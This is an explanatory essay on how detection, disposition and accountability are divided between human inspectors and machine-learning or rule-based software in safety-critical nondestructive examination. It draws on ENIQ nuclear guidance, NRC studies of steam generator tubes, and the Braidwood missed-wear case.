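# Human roles and accountability when machine learning recommends, screens or decides in safety-critical inspection

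## How an inspection decision is made, and three ways to divide it between human and machine

Nondestructive examination means searching a part for flaws without damaging it. Inspectors send ultrasound, X-rays or electric currents into pressure vessels, turbine discs and rails. In medicine factories they check filled vials for particles and cracks. Each inspection ends in a disposition, which is a decision to accept, repair, monitor or reject the item, or take it out of service. Traditionally a trained person read the signals. Over the past decade engineers have begun to use machine-learning models for parts of this reading. These programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

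Cantero-Chinchilla, Wilcox and Croxford (2021) note in *Deep learning in automated ultrasonic NDE* that machines on some mass-production lines already passed or failed parts without human review, though only simple parts of precisely known shape. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, handles messy signals better, so automation is becoming feasible for parts whose signals only a person could interpret before. In 2021, most industries had not moved beyond early trials.

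### One weld, from echo to disposition

An acquisition crew inspecting a pipe weld in an American nuclear power plant may clamp a motorised scanner to the pipe. The scanner moves a probe along the weld. The probe sends pulses of sound into the steel and picks up the echoes, while an encoder records the probe's position. Analysts later interpret the stored data. Sanquist and Harrison (2021) studied this kind of work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* and found it more complex than manual testing, with more equipment and larger teams.

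The crew follows a written procedure that someone has had to prove beforehand. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, for instance, a certified Level II or Level III examiner must show on test blocks with deliberate flaws that the ultrasonic procedure can detect them and allow their accurate evaluation. (The Roman numerals grade people, and have nothing to do with the levels of automation below.)

If data collection fails to capture the echo from a flaw, even a careful reading of the data cannot reveal the flaw. At North Anna Unit 1, examiners scanning by hand missed five large flaws in a steam generator weld, which were found only when the weld leaked during machining. Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues (2022) report in *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* that the probes probably sent sound in at 30 degrees instead of the 40 the procedure specified.

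The next step is detection. Analysts, who often work for a contractor, go through the data in several views and look for indications, which are signals that may or may not come from a defect. Many harmless features, including the edges of the part and the grain of the metal, also send back echoes. At the Shearon Harris plant in 2012, analysts missed a 0.26-inch indication in the recorded data, and a review found it the next year. An NRC inspection report mentioned tight quarters, noise, distraction and fatigue from long hours.

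An analyst who finds an indication must then characterise it, which means deciding whether it is a crack, a pore, trapped slag or just the shape of the metal. At Palisades, analysts detected an indication in a tube through the reactor's lid but attributed it to the shape of the metal. It was a crack, and it grew for 12 years until the plant found a leak in 2018. Sanquist and Harrison trace the mistake to training that concentrated on flaws at the outer surface, and to the habit of comparing each scan only with the previous one, which hid the crack's growth. Neither plant had a second person review the data independently.

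The next step is to measure the flaw's length and depth. The instrument's display can limit how accurately this is done. At the Duane Arnold plant, inspectors in 2007 reported cracks that had already been present at the 1999 and 2005 inspections, and a review concluded that the device's pixelated images were too coarse for sizing depth.

The analyst then compares the result with acceptance criteria, usually limits in a published code. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues explain that engineers do the strength calculations for such codes in advance, for generic structures, so that nobody has to do them afresh for every flaw. The American code for bridge welds sets limits on echo height and flaw length, but according to the National Academies, its rejection thresholds go back to X-ray criteria that had no basis in structural performance. The National Academies also describe trials in which inspectors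 could not tell flat flaws from rounded ones with reasonable accuracy, although flat ones are more dangerous. The researchers therefore wrote criteria for the newer ultrasonic method that do not require this characterisation.

The last step is disposition. If an indication is within the limits, the weld normally stays in service. If it exceeds them, the plant's engineers choose whether to make a repair or calculate in detail whether the pipe can safely run until the next inspection. The analyst signs for the reading, but the plant's owner, which holds the operating licence, decides what to do about the pipe. The whole process assumes that the crew scanned the right weld. Sanquist and colleagues mention an examiner who did everything correctly on a component that the paperwork had wrongly specified.

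### Probability of detection and false calls

Two numbers describe how well an inspection finds defects. Probability of detection is the chance that it finds a defect of a given size and type:

POD(*a*) = P(report | a defect of size *a* is present)

A false call is a report of a defect where there is none. The false-call rate, P(report | no defect is present), depends on the threshold the inspector or machine uses for reporting a defect.

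In an invented example, a scan covers 1,000 positions along a set of welds. Twenty positions contain cracks, all the same size, and the other 980 are sound. A position is reported if its echo rises above a chosen percentage of a reference echo.

| Reporting threshold | Cracks reported (of 20) | Probability of detection | False calls (of 980) | Share of positions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 50% | 2 | 1.2% |
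| 50% | 15 | 75% | 20 | 3.5% |
| 30% | 18 | 90% | 98 | 11.6% |
| 20% | 19 | 95% | 294 | 31.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% finds five more cracks but adds 18 false calls, a trade-off most people would accept. Lowering it from 30% to 20% finds one more crack and adds 196 false calls. The trade-off exists because some cracks echo weakly (they may lie at a bad angle to the beam) and some crack-free metal echoes strongly, so no threshold separates the two groups. Moving the threshold can't improve both numbers at once, but a better probe or a better model can.

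When a machine reports and a human reviews its reports, the last column shows the flag rate. This is the share of the data that the machine passes on, and it determines the human's workload.

People also have thresholds, but these cannot be read directly. Sanquist and Harrison use evidence from radiology because there is very little research on analysts of encoded ultrasonic data. In Garland's 1959 work, experienced radiologists missed 30% of the positive findings on chest X-rays and wrongly reported disease on 2% of the negative ones. Radiologists disagreed with each other on 30% of cases, and one physician reading the same images twice disagreed with himself on 20%. More recent work puts the error rate at about 3.5 to 4% of all imaging studies. This rate is not directly comparable with Garland's 30% miss rate, because his is a share of positive findings and the later one is a share of all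 studies, most of which may well contain nothing to miss.

Trials measure the probability of detection with limited precision. If the true value were 90%, an inspector would still find 29 cracks out of 29 about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A perfect score on 29 cracks therefore supports a claim of "at least 90%" with roughly 95% confidence, and a perfect score on ten supports a much weaker claim. Performance in the plant can also differ from performance in a trial. American reactor inspections must pass blind tests on samples with known flaws before use. In the foreword to the 2022 report, an NRC engineer expresses confidence that inspections which pass will find flaws "under ideal conditions", but adds that field conditions often aren't ideal, and that the equipment and procedures could have detected the flaws that inspectors missed over the previous two decades.

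### Three arrangements

If a trained model reads the 1,000 positions and performs at the level shown in the 30% row, it flags 116 positions, of which 18 are cracks, and misses two other cracks. What happens to those two depends on how the plant divides the work between human and machine.

In an advisory arrangement, the machine recommends, and the inspector examines all the data and decides. The inspector may therefore still find the two cracks the machine did not flag. Suppose the inspector finds 75% of cracks when working alone. If the inspector's misses are independent of the machine's, and the inspector accepts every correct flag, together they find 1 − (0.10 × 0.25) = 97.5% of cracks. Both conditions are optimistic, because a badly angled crack is hard for both to detect, and people sometimes reject correct advice (disuse) or accept wrong advice (misuse).

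In a supervisory arrangement, the machine screens the data, and the inspector oversees the machine and examines only what it flags. The inspector examines 116 positions instead of 1,000. Nobody looks at the other 884, two of which are cracked. If the inspector confirms 95% of the real cracks that the machine flags, together they find 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all the cracks.

In an autonomous arrangement, the machine accepts or rejects the item without human review. People are accountable for approving, monitoring and stopping the machine. The detection rate stays at the machine's own 90%, and all 98 false calls lead to rejections or needless repairs.

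The labels are easy to confuse because they don't all refer to the same party. "Advisory" and "autonomous" refer to the machine, which advises in the first case and decides in the second, while "supervisory" refers to the human, who supervises.

In this example, the supervisory arrangement finds fewer cracks than any other, including the machine alone, because an inspector who sees only flagged data can remove flags but cannot add any. The inspector removes false calls, which can be very valuable because the machine can then run at a lower threshold than anyone would tolerate if every flag meant a repair. But screening is already part of the acceptance decision, since anything the machine leaves unflagged has passed.

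The phrase "human in the loop" hides these differences. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, compare a video recommender that takes corrections from people with a program that warns a physician about a prescription. They would call only the recommender "human-in-the-loop", because it makes its own choices, although human and machine exchange information in both cases. They would call the physician's aid "AI-in-the-loop", because the physician decides. Accuracy figures for the model may be enough where the model decides, but they argue that where a person decides, the evaluation has to include the person. When a model advises a weld inspector, that means measuring the 97.5% for inspector and model together, not the 90% for the model alone.

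### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance. It is usually credited as the origin of a ten-level scale for dividing work between human and machine, from manual work to full automation. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) summarises the levels in between, where the machine may suggest options, recommend one or make the decision, while the human decides, approves or vetoes.

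A single scale of automation does not easily describe a weld examination in which a machine finds the indications and an engineer decides what to do about the pipe. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gives each part its own level. An encoded weld examination with a screening model is then highly automated for acquisition, where a motor moves the probe, and for detection, but not for disposition. A plain ultrasonic thickness gauge is a simpler example of the same profile. It calculates the wall thickness unaided, and an engineer decides what to do about a thin wall.

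Detection and disposition can reasonably have different levels of automation because disposition needs information that isn't in the scan. Detection needs the echoes, but disposition also depends on the load on the pipe, how fast such cracks grow and when the next shutdown falls. Irons and colleagues also cite evidence that automating acquisition, analysis and action brings more benefit and fewer problems than automating the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate automation of decisions when the stakes are high, because a person left out of the process may not know enough to take over when the machine fails.

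For inspection, Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues propose five levels. At Level 0 there is no autonomous system. Level 1 corresponds to the advisory arrangement, in which the operator examines all the data and makes all the decisions. Level 2 covers most supervisory arrangements. The operator examines some of the data and the system makes some decisions, such as accepting a part when it is highly confident. Level 3 corresponds to the autonomous arrangement, in which the system examines all the data and makes all the decisions within a given inspection scenario. An operator still designs the inspection and "supervises" the system at this level, but doesn't review the flags one by one. At Level 4 there is no human intervention.

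Their scale combines examining and deciding into one number, which is the problem the types were meant to solve. (European nuclear guidance has its own scheme, which distinguishes four uses of a model.) In system design, though, they see advantages for industry in separate models for detection and characterisation, because a person can audit what passes from one to the other. An error like the one at Palisades, where the signal was visible but misinterpreted, would be harder to locate in a single large model.

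### Four meanings of "responsible"

Writers on automation use "responsible" in at least four senses and seldom say which they mean. The first is doing the task. When Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues divide "responsibilities" between humans and autonomous systems, they mostly mean who examines the data and who produces the decision. The second is having the authority to decide, including the authority to overrule whoever examined the data. In the third, a person or company must answer to an employer or regulator, who may demand an explanation and impose a penalty. The fourth is being legally liable to compensate people hurt by a failure.

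In the weld example, these were already separate before any model was introduced. A contractor's analyst reads the data, and the owner's engineers have authority over the pipe. The analyst answers to the contractor, and the owner answers to the NRC. If the pipe bursts, a court may have to decide who pays. Plant owners routinely contract out the reading but keep their licence obligations.

When a model replaces the analyst, it takes over the reading, while the other three kinds of responsibility stay where they were or shift among people and organisations. A regulator can question a company, fine it or withdraw its licence. These measures don't work on a program, which can't explain itself at a hearing or be deterred by a fine. A program also has no assets to pay compensation, so the owner, the contractor or the developer pays, depending on the country's law.

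Authority is the harder case, because in an autonomous arrangement the machine makes each decision. But people approved the model for that class of parts, chose its threshold, and can switch it off. Whoever picked the 30% row over the 20% row accepted, before the first scan, that two cracks in twenty would pass instead of one. That person exercised authority over every item in advance, even though no human sees the individual welds.

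A supervisory arrangement can leave people responsible for decisions they don't control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Irons and colleagues draw on earlier research for the principle that people should control the decisions for which others hold them responsible, especially when the stakes are high. The arrangement breaks that principle if an inspector signs for the whole weld, because she answers for 1,000 positions and has seen 116. Her employer can let her open the other 884, which gives up most of the saving, or can make the people who approved the model and set its threshold answer for those positions.

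## How European nuclear guidance divides responsibility between analyst and model

European nuclear utilities have guidance from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) that bears on who is responsible for positions the inspector never sees. ENIQ's members include utilities, inspection companies and research centres. Most members of its steering committee represent utilities, and the committee approves everything the network publishes, according to *Technical Area 8 European Network for Inspection and Qualification*, a page from SNETP, the nuclear technology platform that hosts the network. The companies that must answer to regulators therefore have final approval over the guidance.

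ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (RP13, 2021) covers models that analyse inspection data. Qualification is formal proof that an inspection procedure, its equipment and its people can do the job. It usually combines a technical justification, which is a written case built from evidence and physical reasoning, with practical trials on test pieces containing deliberate flaws. A panel of experts called the qualification body assesses both.

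ENIQ has not revised RP13. SNETP's *ENIQ reports*, the network's publication list, still shows Issue 1. The framework document above RP13, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), reached Issue 5 in April 2026. Issue 5 adds RP13 to its table of recommended practices with a one-sentence description but gives no other guidance on machine learning. The 2021 division of work therefore still stands, although organisations may use ENIQ's recommendations as they see fit.

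### Four uses of a model

ENIQ distinguishes four ways of using a model and ties the extent of qualification to each.

| Use | What the analyst examines | What needs qualification | Where ENIQ places responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | All the data, separately from the model | The model, because its results may influence the analyst | No explicit statement, but people do the primary analysis |
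| Alerts | All the data, with suspicious areas marked | The model, because its alerts influence the analyst | The analyst |
| Screening | Only the areas the model flags | Detection and positioning, plus characterisation and sizing if the model does them | The model, for unflagged areas |
| Autonomous analysis | None of the data | Detection, positioning, characterisation and sizing | No explicit statement |

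The independent check and the alerts are advisory arrangements, because a person still reads all the data. Screening is supervisory, and the Swedish plant Ringhals uses it for its reactor head penetrations. Autonomous analysis still leaves some decisions to people, since the plant's engineers can decide what to do about any crack the model detects. But if the model detects nothing, the weld stays in service without anyone having looked at the data.

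ENIQ groups models that process the data before a person reads it, for instance by removing noise, with those that screen it. The analyst still goes through every position but sees only the processed signal, so she cannot see an echo that the model has removed. ENIQ requires qualification of every part of the analysis that such processing influences.

ASTM, an American standards organisation, published a guide to assisted defect recognition in radiography (ASTM, 2021). Like ENIQ's guidance, it bases the level of qualification on how far the software is integrated into the inspection, but it does not cover uses without human review. ENIQ's guidance does, though its specific requirements for autonomous analysis are one sentence long.

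### Why a second opinion needs qualification

ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification however the plant uses it, even as an independent check, where a person still does the whole analysis. The two analyses are meant to be independent, but the model's results could bias the person, and the check would then work like a system of alerts.

This conclusion is broader than the argument for it. A plant can protect the first reading by making the analyst file her results before anyone opens the model's, though she may still take less care if she knows a second reading follows. Filing first does not settle what happens when the two readings disagree, and this seems to me an even better reason for qualification.

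In the invented example of 20 cracks, a plant that follows up everything either the inspector or the model reports finds 97.5% of them. If it follows up only what both report, it finds 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%, less than the inspector's 75% alone. ENIQ mentions that the check might reveal false calls, and a plant that used it for that purpose would be moving towards following up only what both report.

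A poor model can do harm even without a formal rule. Suppose it finds only 20% of cracks, so it confirms three of the 15 the inspector reports. If she loses confidence and withdraws half of the other 12, she removes six real cracks from the report. The model adds one of the five she missed, so the total falls from 15 to 10. With the 90% model, the same habit would remove less than one real crack on average, and the model would add four or five.

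Qualifying the model establishes which of these models the plant has, but not how often inspectors withdraw correct findings. Measuring that requires testing the inspector and the model together. ENIQ's flow chart keeps a blind test for human analysts, but RP13 does not specify that they see the model's results during the test.

ENIQ's guidance on qualification levels (2025) lets the parties agree how much evidence an inspection needs, depending partly on its complexity and novelty. A model that gives a second opinion could reasonably need less evidence than one that screens.

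### Who stands behind an unflagged area

For screening, ENIQ writes that responsibility for areas without indications "is taken over by the ML model". Of the four meanings of "responsible", only doing the task fits a program, since no regulator can sanction one. ENIQ uses the statement to explain why qualification must concentrate on detection and positioning. This narrow meaning is enough for that explanation, because no analyst will catch a crack that the model misses in those areas. If the statement were about accountability, nobody would be accountable for 884 of the example's 1,000 positions.

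The 2026 ENIQ methodology makes the plant operator responsible for ensuring that inspections are adequate and for proving this to the regulator. The operator also has "ultimate responsibility" for the inspection procedure and the technical justification, even if the inspection vendor writes them. The vendor carries out the inspection. The qualification body assesses the evidence and issues certificates, but where regulations require qualification, only the regulator can approve the inspection.

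If a crack turns up in an area the model did not flag, the operator answers to the regulator. The operator can ask the vendor why the justification covered such cracks, and ask the qualification body whether the trial included any. The analyst did what the procedure required. RP13 does not state that she is answerable only for the flagged areas, but the procedure is a natural place to say so. ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Inspection Procedures* (2026) recommends that each procedure describe the roles and responsibilities of the people involved, from technicians to the technical authority. A plant could also use the procedure to name whoever approved the model's threshold.

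The company that trains the model has no separate place in this scheme, which could matter because vendors may not build their own models. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry*, a 2019 report from the research centre VTT, found that vendors were interested in machine learning but considered its development outside their expertise. A vendor may therefore have to give the operator a justification for a model someone else built, and the operator is responsible for that justification. The qualification body can also be part of the operator's organisation. In that case, if independence is required, the methodology calls for a quality system that protects the body's independence from commercial pressure.

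Lloyd's Register, which sets and checks standards for ships, has a guidance note on machine learning in nondestructive examination. Its summary states that responsibility for inspection outcomes "remains with qualified personnel and organisations". This is compatible with ENIQ's sentence about the model, though it sounds like the opposite, if ENIQ means responsibility for interpreting the data and Lloyd's Register means accountability for the result. The summary does not divide responsibility between the personnel and the organisations. If a model screens out data containing a crack, "personnel" could mean the analyst who never saw the crack or the engineer who approved the model.

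The note is advisory and does not replace mandatory requirements. Amin (2026) explains in *Acceptance and adoption of new and advanced NDE in maritime* that Lloyd's Register's own rules require a qualification and demonstration programme for advanced inspection methods. The methods he lists include phased-array ultrasound and digital radiography, but not machine learning.

### Freezing the model and testing it on unseen data

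ENIQ requires a frozen model, which has stopped learning, so that the version used in the plant is the one that was certified. It describes a way to keep improving the model, in which the frozen version does the inspections while a copy learns from the new data. Nobody may use the copy's results until the copy has been qualified as the next version. ENIQ leaves such continuous-learning schemes outside RP13's scope.

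The methodology recommends time limits for people's certificates, but certificates for procedures and equipment can remain valid indefinitely unless something changes. ENIQ treats a frozen model like other inspection software, so the model's approval apparently doesn't need periodic renewal as the analyst's does. If retraining or another change might affect the outcome of the qualification, the qualification body must reassess the procedure and issue a new certificate.

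ENIQ expects a frozen model to perform in the plant as it did in the trial, while even experienced inspectors vary. But a model that misses a certain kind of echo will miss it again at the next inspection, when a different analyst might have noticed it.

The trial must use data kept out of the model's development, because a model can fit its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones, a problem known as overfitting. ENIQ separates three datasets. Developers train the model on one and check its progress on another. The qualification body designs and controls the third and uses it only for qualification. Keeping the datasets independent takes some care, because flaw data are scarce and developers often make many altered copies of a few real flaws. If copies of the same crack end up in both the training and test data, the test no longer shows how the model performs on new flaws.

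Scarce flaw data also makes it harder to prove that a model detects flaws reliably. In a conventional qualification, engineers can test a few flaws that are physically difficult to detect and argue from physics that the method will find the easier ones. A model may miss a flaw that is obvious to a person if its training data contained few like it. ENIQ therefore suggests treating under-represented flaw types as worst cases too, and expects the justification to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. Without physical reasoning, detecting all ten flaws in a test supports only a claim of at least 74% detection with 95% confidence.

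This is in some tension with the methodology, which requires a procedure to set out its decision steps in full. ENIQ considers procedures that don't do so unsuitable for qualification, because their results could depend too much on an expert's experience. Nobody can write out a neural network's reasoning this way. Freezing the model removes the dependence on an individual expert but does not make the steps traceable, and Issue 5 does not address this difference.

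For machine learning, ENIQ also recommends using one blind trial to test both the procedure and the people, because the operator's role is smaller. Conventionally, an open trial tests the procedure first, and the team knows about the flaws and must explain its results in detail. A blind trial then tests the people, who do not know what the test piece contains. The combined trial for machine learning may include flaws below the required size to show how much margin the model has.

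This makes sense for autonomous analysis but is less convincing for alerts, because the analyst still reads everything and decides. The 2026 methodology still recommends separate tests for procedures and people, since this shows where a weakness is. If an analyst working with alerts misses a crack in a combined trial, the assessors need the model's separate output to know whether the model flagged the crack and she dismissed it.

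### False calls as an early warning

Even a frozen model can perform worse if the data change, for example because the plant inspects a type of weld that was rare in training. Missed cracks are a poor warning because nobody knows about them at the time, so ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate. Most positions contain no flaw, so there are far more opportunities for false calls than for misses, and ENIQ expects a decline in performance to appear first in the false-call rate.

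In the example, a model with a 10% false-call rate produces about 98 false calls on 980 sound positions. If unfamiliar welds raise the rate to 15%, it produces 147, well beyond ordinary chance variation. If detection also falls from 90% to 80%, the model finds 16 cracks instead of 18. The analyst can see the 49 extra false calls but not the two extra misses.

The warning works only if the model flags more when the data is unfamiliar. Poor contact between probe and metal could weaken all the echoes, which, much like raising the reporting threshold, would reduce both false calls and the number of cracks found. Analysts would have less work, and nothing would alert the plant to the problem. A sharp fall in false calls therefore deserves investigation too, though ENIQ mentions only a rise.

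Someone also has to determine which of the model's calls are false. When the model screens data, the analyst does this as she reviews its flags, but any real cracks she wrongly dismisses are counted as false calls. When the model analyses data autonomously, the plant needs follow-up examinations or regular human review of samples to identify false calls. RP13 does not specify who should keep the count, but the methodology makes the operator responsible for ensuring that the qualification results remain applicable.

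### What changes for the inspector

ENIQ sees no difference for inspectors between using qualified machine-learning software and using conventional automated analysis, because both are "versioned software in the eyes of the operator". This is reasonable as far as handling the software is concerned, since the inspector opens an approved version and follows a procedure in either case. But many analysts have read their data without either kind of software, and a screen that marks suspicious areas, or hides the rest, changes their work considerably.

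The claim is also hard to reconcile with ENIQ's own case for qualification, which depends on the model influencing the analyst. Experiments on people who check automated aids support the concern about this influence. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper on decisions in AI-supported nondestructive testing, uses cognitive psychology to analyse typical errors of judgement and recommends training, explainable systems and a deliberate division of tasks. It also leaves ultimate responsibility with the human. If an employer holds an analyst responsible for her response to alerts, she needs to know what kinds of flaws the model tends to miss, and she needs practice in disagreeing with it.

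RP13 gives little help with such training. In its methodology, ENIQ is more cautious about people in general. It acknowledges that qualification alone cannot ensure that they work effectively during an actual inspection, and recommends measures such as audits, repeat inspections and freedom from excessive time pressure. When a model screens the data, a repeat inspection could include a sample of the areas it left unflagged, which the analyst would otherwise never see.

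## Steam generator tubes: software as one of two independent analysts

At Shearon Harris and Palisades, nobody gave the ultrasonic data an independent second reading. For steam generator tubes, American plants commonly have two teams read the same data and another analyst settle their disagreements. Software has done part of this reading since the 1980s. The conventional programs follow hand-written rules and do not learn from examples. But plants that use them have had to decide how programs and people should check each other, and machine learning raises the same problem.

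### Inspecting the tubes

A pressurised-water reactor heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. Pumps drive this water through thousands of narrow tubes inside a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that turns the turbine. The tubes are the thinnest part of the boundary around the reactor's coolant, and a leak lets radioactive water into the steam side of the plant. The plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, require the owner to plug a tube if a flaw reaches 40% of the way through its wall.

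Inspectors check the tubes with eddy currents. An alternating current in a coil inside the tube creates a changing magnetic field, which drives small eddy currents around the tube's metal wall. A crack or worn patch disturbs these currents and changes the coil's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) by about one part in a million. The instrument records the change as a voltage and a phase angle, and the angle helps analysts estimate the flaw's depth. Dents, deposits and steel supports also change the impedance, so analysts have to tell harmless signals from those caused by flaws.

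Inspectors normally scan the full length of a tube with a bobbin coil, which is wound around the body of the probe. In tests at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, operators pulled the probe through at about half a metre per second. The probe works at several frequencies. Combining the 400 and 100 kHz signals cancels much of the response from the support plates, while a 20 kHz signal shows where the plates are. If the bobbin data look suspicious, inspectors can return with a slower rotating probe, which scans around the tube wall.

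### The three analysts

A primary analyst and a secondary analyst read the bobbin data and report separately. A resolution analyst then compares the two reports and settles the differences. In a large inspection, teams fill the first two roles. The second reading is meant to catch what the first missed, and the resolution analyst makes sure that not every doubtful call leads to more work.

*Automated analysis of eddy current data*, *Automated analysis of eddy current data*, describes an early attempt to have a computer do this reading.

 

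The system, called IEDA, matched independent human analysts in speed, accuracy and precision, according to its developers. It also kept a database of dents and other signals that analysts normally left out of their reports.

### What the software does

Argonne completed *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* in 2012, and the NRC published it in 2016. The report describes the later commercial programs and names four, from AREVA, Corestar, Westinghouse and Zetec. It classes conventional tools of this kind as expert systems, which apply thresholds and rules that people have written.

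Such a program first finds landmarks, such as the tube ends and support plates, because different rules apply in different parts of the tube. It filters the data to reduce noise and marks any signal above a set voltage. It then compares each marked signal's phase angle, voltage and estimated depth with the rules for each type of damage. If it can't find all the landmarks in a tube, a person analyses that tube's data.

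A skilled analyst chooses the program's settings by trying them on sample data. In a sense, the analyst does the learning and the program stores the result, so the program, like a trained model, can handle a flaw type poorly if the samples don't include it.

Framatome (2025) markets AIDA, a system with several independent algorithms for each kind of probe, but does not state in its product sheet whether any of them use machine learning. The company claims more than 150 deployments at over 57 nuclear units, an analysis time of one to two seconds per tube, and a crew typically one-third the size needed for manual analysis. It also claims a high probability of detection and few false calls, but gives no figures for either.

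Software can replace the secondary analyst, the primary analyst or both. If it replaces one, a person still reads all the data, and the program works much like ENIQ's independent check. If it replaces both, people may see only what the programs flag, so their role is supervisory. Exelon's Braidwood plant in Illinois was using software in both roles by 2006, with human analysts reviewing each program's flags.

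EPRI, the power industry's research institute, publishes the examination guidelines for these tubes, now in Revision 8. Under Revision 7, which Argonne used, a program must show at least 80% detection with 90% confidence for every flaw category in a standard database. Finding 11 flaws out of 11 would be enough for one category, because a program with an 80% detection rate would do that only about 8.6% of the time (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086). The test records false calls but does not count them against the program. A second, plant-specific test uses signals from that plant and similar ones, and the plant may consider false calls then.

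If software performs both analyses, the guidelines call for independent systems, meaning ones that use different types of algorithm. Two vendors' products may not meet this condition if they detect signals in similar ways. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the programs characterised the signals.

### Eleven teams and one mock-up

To find out how well human teams perform, Argonne built a mock-up of 400 tubes, each with nine short test sections. It contained just over 300 flaws, about half of which extended more than 80% of the way through the tube wall. Most of the flaws were cracks grown in the laboratory, and specialists from industry, Argonne and the NRC checked that their signals looked realistic. The mock-up also had dents, deposits and simulated supports, some with flaws and some without.

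Argonne reports in NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009) that eleven teams analysed the same recorded data. Each team had a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst, who each filed a report on three sets of data. An Argonne proctor watched the work. Because the recordings were the same, differences between teams came from interpretation, not from how the probe was moved.

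The teams detected the most dangerous cracks, those that would fail or leak at three times the pressure difference across the tube wall, with a probability above 95% at support plates and in the free spans between them. Bobbin false-call rates were about 2% at support plates and 0.1% in the free spans. In the tubesheet, the thick plate that holds the tube ends, teams using rotating probes found about 75% of cracks that started on the inner surface.

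Dents were much harder to analyze. The bobbin false-call rate for inner-surface cracks there was 44%, so the final decision depended on the rotating probe. But the rotating-probe data sometimes led analysts to dismiss real cracks that they had correctly called from the bobbin data.

Some teams were clearly better than others at finding inner-surface cracks at support plates. The probability that chance explained the spread between teams was below 0.1%. For outer-surface cracks at the same plates, chance could easily explain the spread. A plant choosing two teams would want their results for each type of flaw, since an overall average could hide a shared weakness.

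Every team that analysed the rotating-probe data missed one crack that went 99% of the way through the wall. The crack was very short and gave a strong bobbin signal but a weak one on the rotating probe. If eleven teams each had an independent 10% chance of missing it, all eleven would miss it about once in 100 billion tries. Their misses were clearly not independent. The teams could all miss the crack without copying one another because they all had the same weak signal.

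These results come from a laboratory, and NRC notes that working steam generators probably have somewhat more background noise. In the trial, machined notches and slots were also easier to find than cracks of similar depth, at least for flaws 40% or more through the wall, so qualifying a program mainly on notches may overstate how well it performs.

### Software on the same tubes

Argonne later ran Zetec's program on bobbin data from this mock-up. Argonne used a small group of tubes to adjust the program's settings, then analysed the rest and compared the program's detection with the human teams' results. At support plates and in free spans, the program's detection matched or exceeded the teams' if Argonne accepted more false calls.

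The improvement came from applying several sets of rules to the same stretch of tube. The program reports any signal that meets every condition in at least one set. Adding sets, like adding readers and following up everything any of them reports, finds more flaws but also produces more false calls. Near the top of the tubesheet, the program found nearly all the important flaws but also reported flaws in more than 30% of sound sections.

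Multiple sets of rules also produce conflicting entries within one program. In one case, the software made five entries for a single flaw, with voltages from 0.54 to 1.95. In another, one set of rules placed a flaw on the inside of the tube while another placed it on the outside. Someone has to decide which entry is right, so even a program used alone may need a resolution analyst.

The comparison probably favours the software a little, because Argonne knew which flaws the mock-up contained and could revise the settings after seeing the results. Analysts at a plant do not know which flaws are in its tubes. Still, the study is good evidence that threshold-based software can detect known flaw types as well as people can.

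The software can miss flaws that a person would notice, because it doesn't report flaw-like signals below a minimum voltage and human analysts have no such limit. It can also miss flaws in a gap between two regions of the tube, or apply the wrong rules because it has mislabelled a support. New kinds of damage are a particular risk if the qualification data contain nothing like them. For these reasons, NRC's study recommends keeping some manual analysis, especially where software replaces both teams.

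### The signal that analysts rejected twice

The NRC described a failure of such a panel in Information Notice 2010-05. At Braidwood Unit 1 in 2009, software flagged a distorted signal near the top of the tubesheet, and an analyst accepted it for further investigation. A rotating probe then indicated wear 73% of the way through the wall. Exelon pressure-tested the tube, which did not leak, and plugged it.

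When Exelon went back to the older recordings, it found that the indication had been there since 2006. NRC (2010) gives the history of the two programs and their human reviewers:

| Inspection | Primary program | Secondary program | Human review and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Flagged a distorted signal | Flagged a possible loose part, but no distorted signal | Analysts rejected both flags; no follow-up |
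| 2007 | Flagged a distorted signal | No distorted signal | Analyst rejected the flag; no follow-up |
| 2009 | Flagged a distorted signal | No distorted signal | Analyst accepted the flag; rotating probe found deep wear |

The primary program flagged the location in all three inspections. Exelon concluded that it should have plugged the tube in 2007, when the indication was already about as large as it was in 2009. It attributed the event to analysts' lack of rigour in reviewing the 2006 and 2007 signals, and listed the secondary program's failure to flag the distortion as a contributing cause.

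The two readings disagreed in 2007, but only before the human review. After the primary team's analyst rejected the flag, neither team had a distorted signal to report at that location, so a resolution analyst comparing only the final reports would have found agreement. To preserve the disagreement, the plant would have had to compare the programs' flags before anyone could delete them.

The analysts' mistake is understandable because plants with this type of tubing, Alloy 690, have very little damage, so many of the flags that reach an analyst are false. But this location called for extra care because Exelon had found a loose object nearby in 2003, could not remove it, and plugged the surrounding tubes. By 2007 Exelon could no longer find the object. It later suspected that the object had moved and worn the tube.

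Exelon changed its guidelines so that analysts must manually review the available frequencies before deciding whether such a signal needs more work. It also added the case to the training and testing of both analysts and software, and reconsidered the secondary program's settings. The NRC also suggested inserting data from a tube with a known flaw, a "Judas" tube, into the stream that analysts review, to test whether they still accept a real flaw after a long run of false calls.

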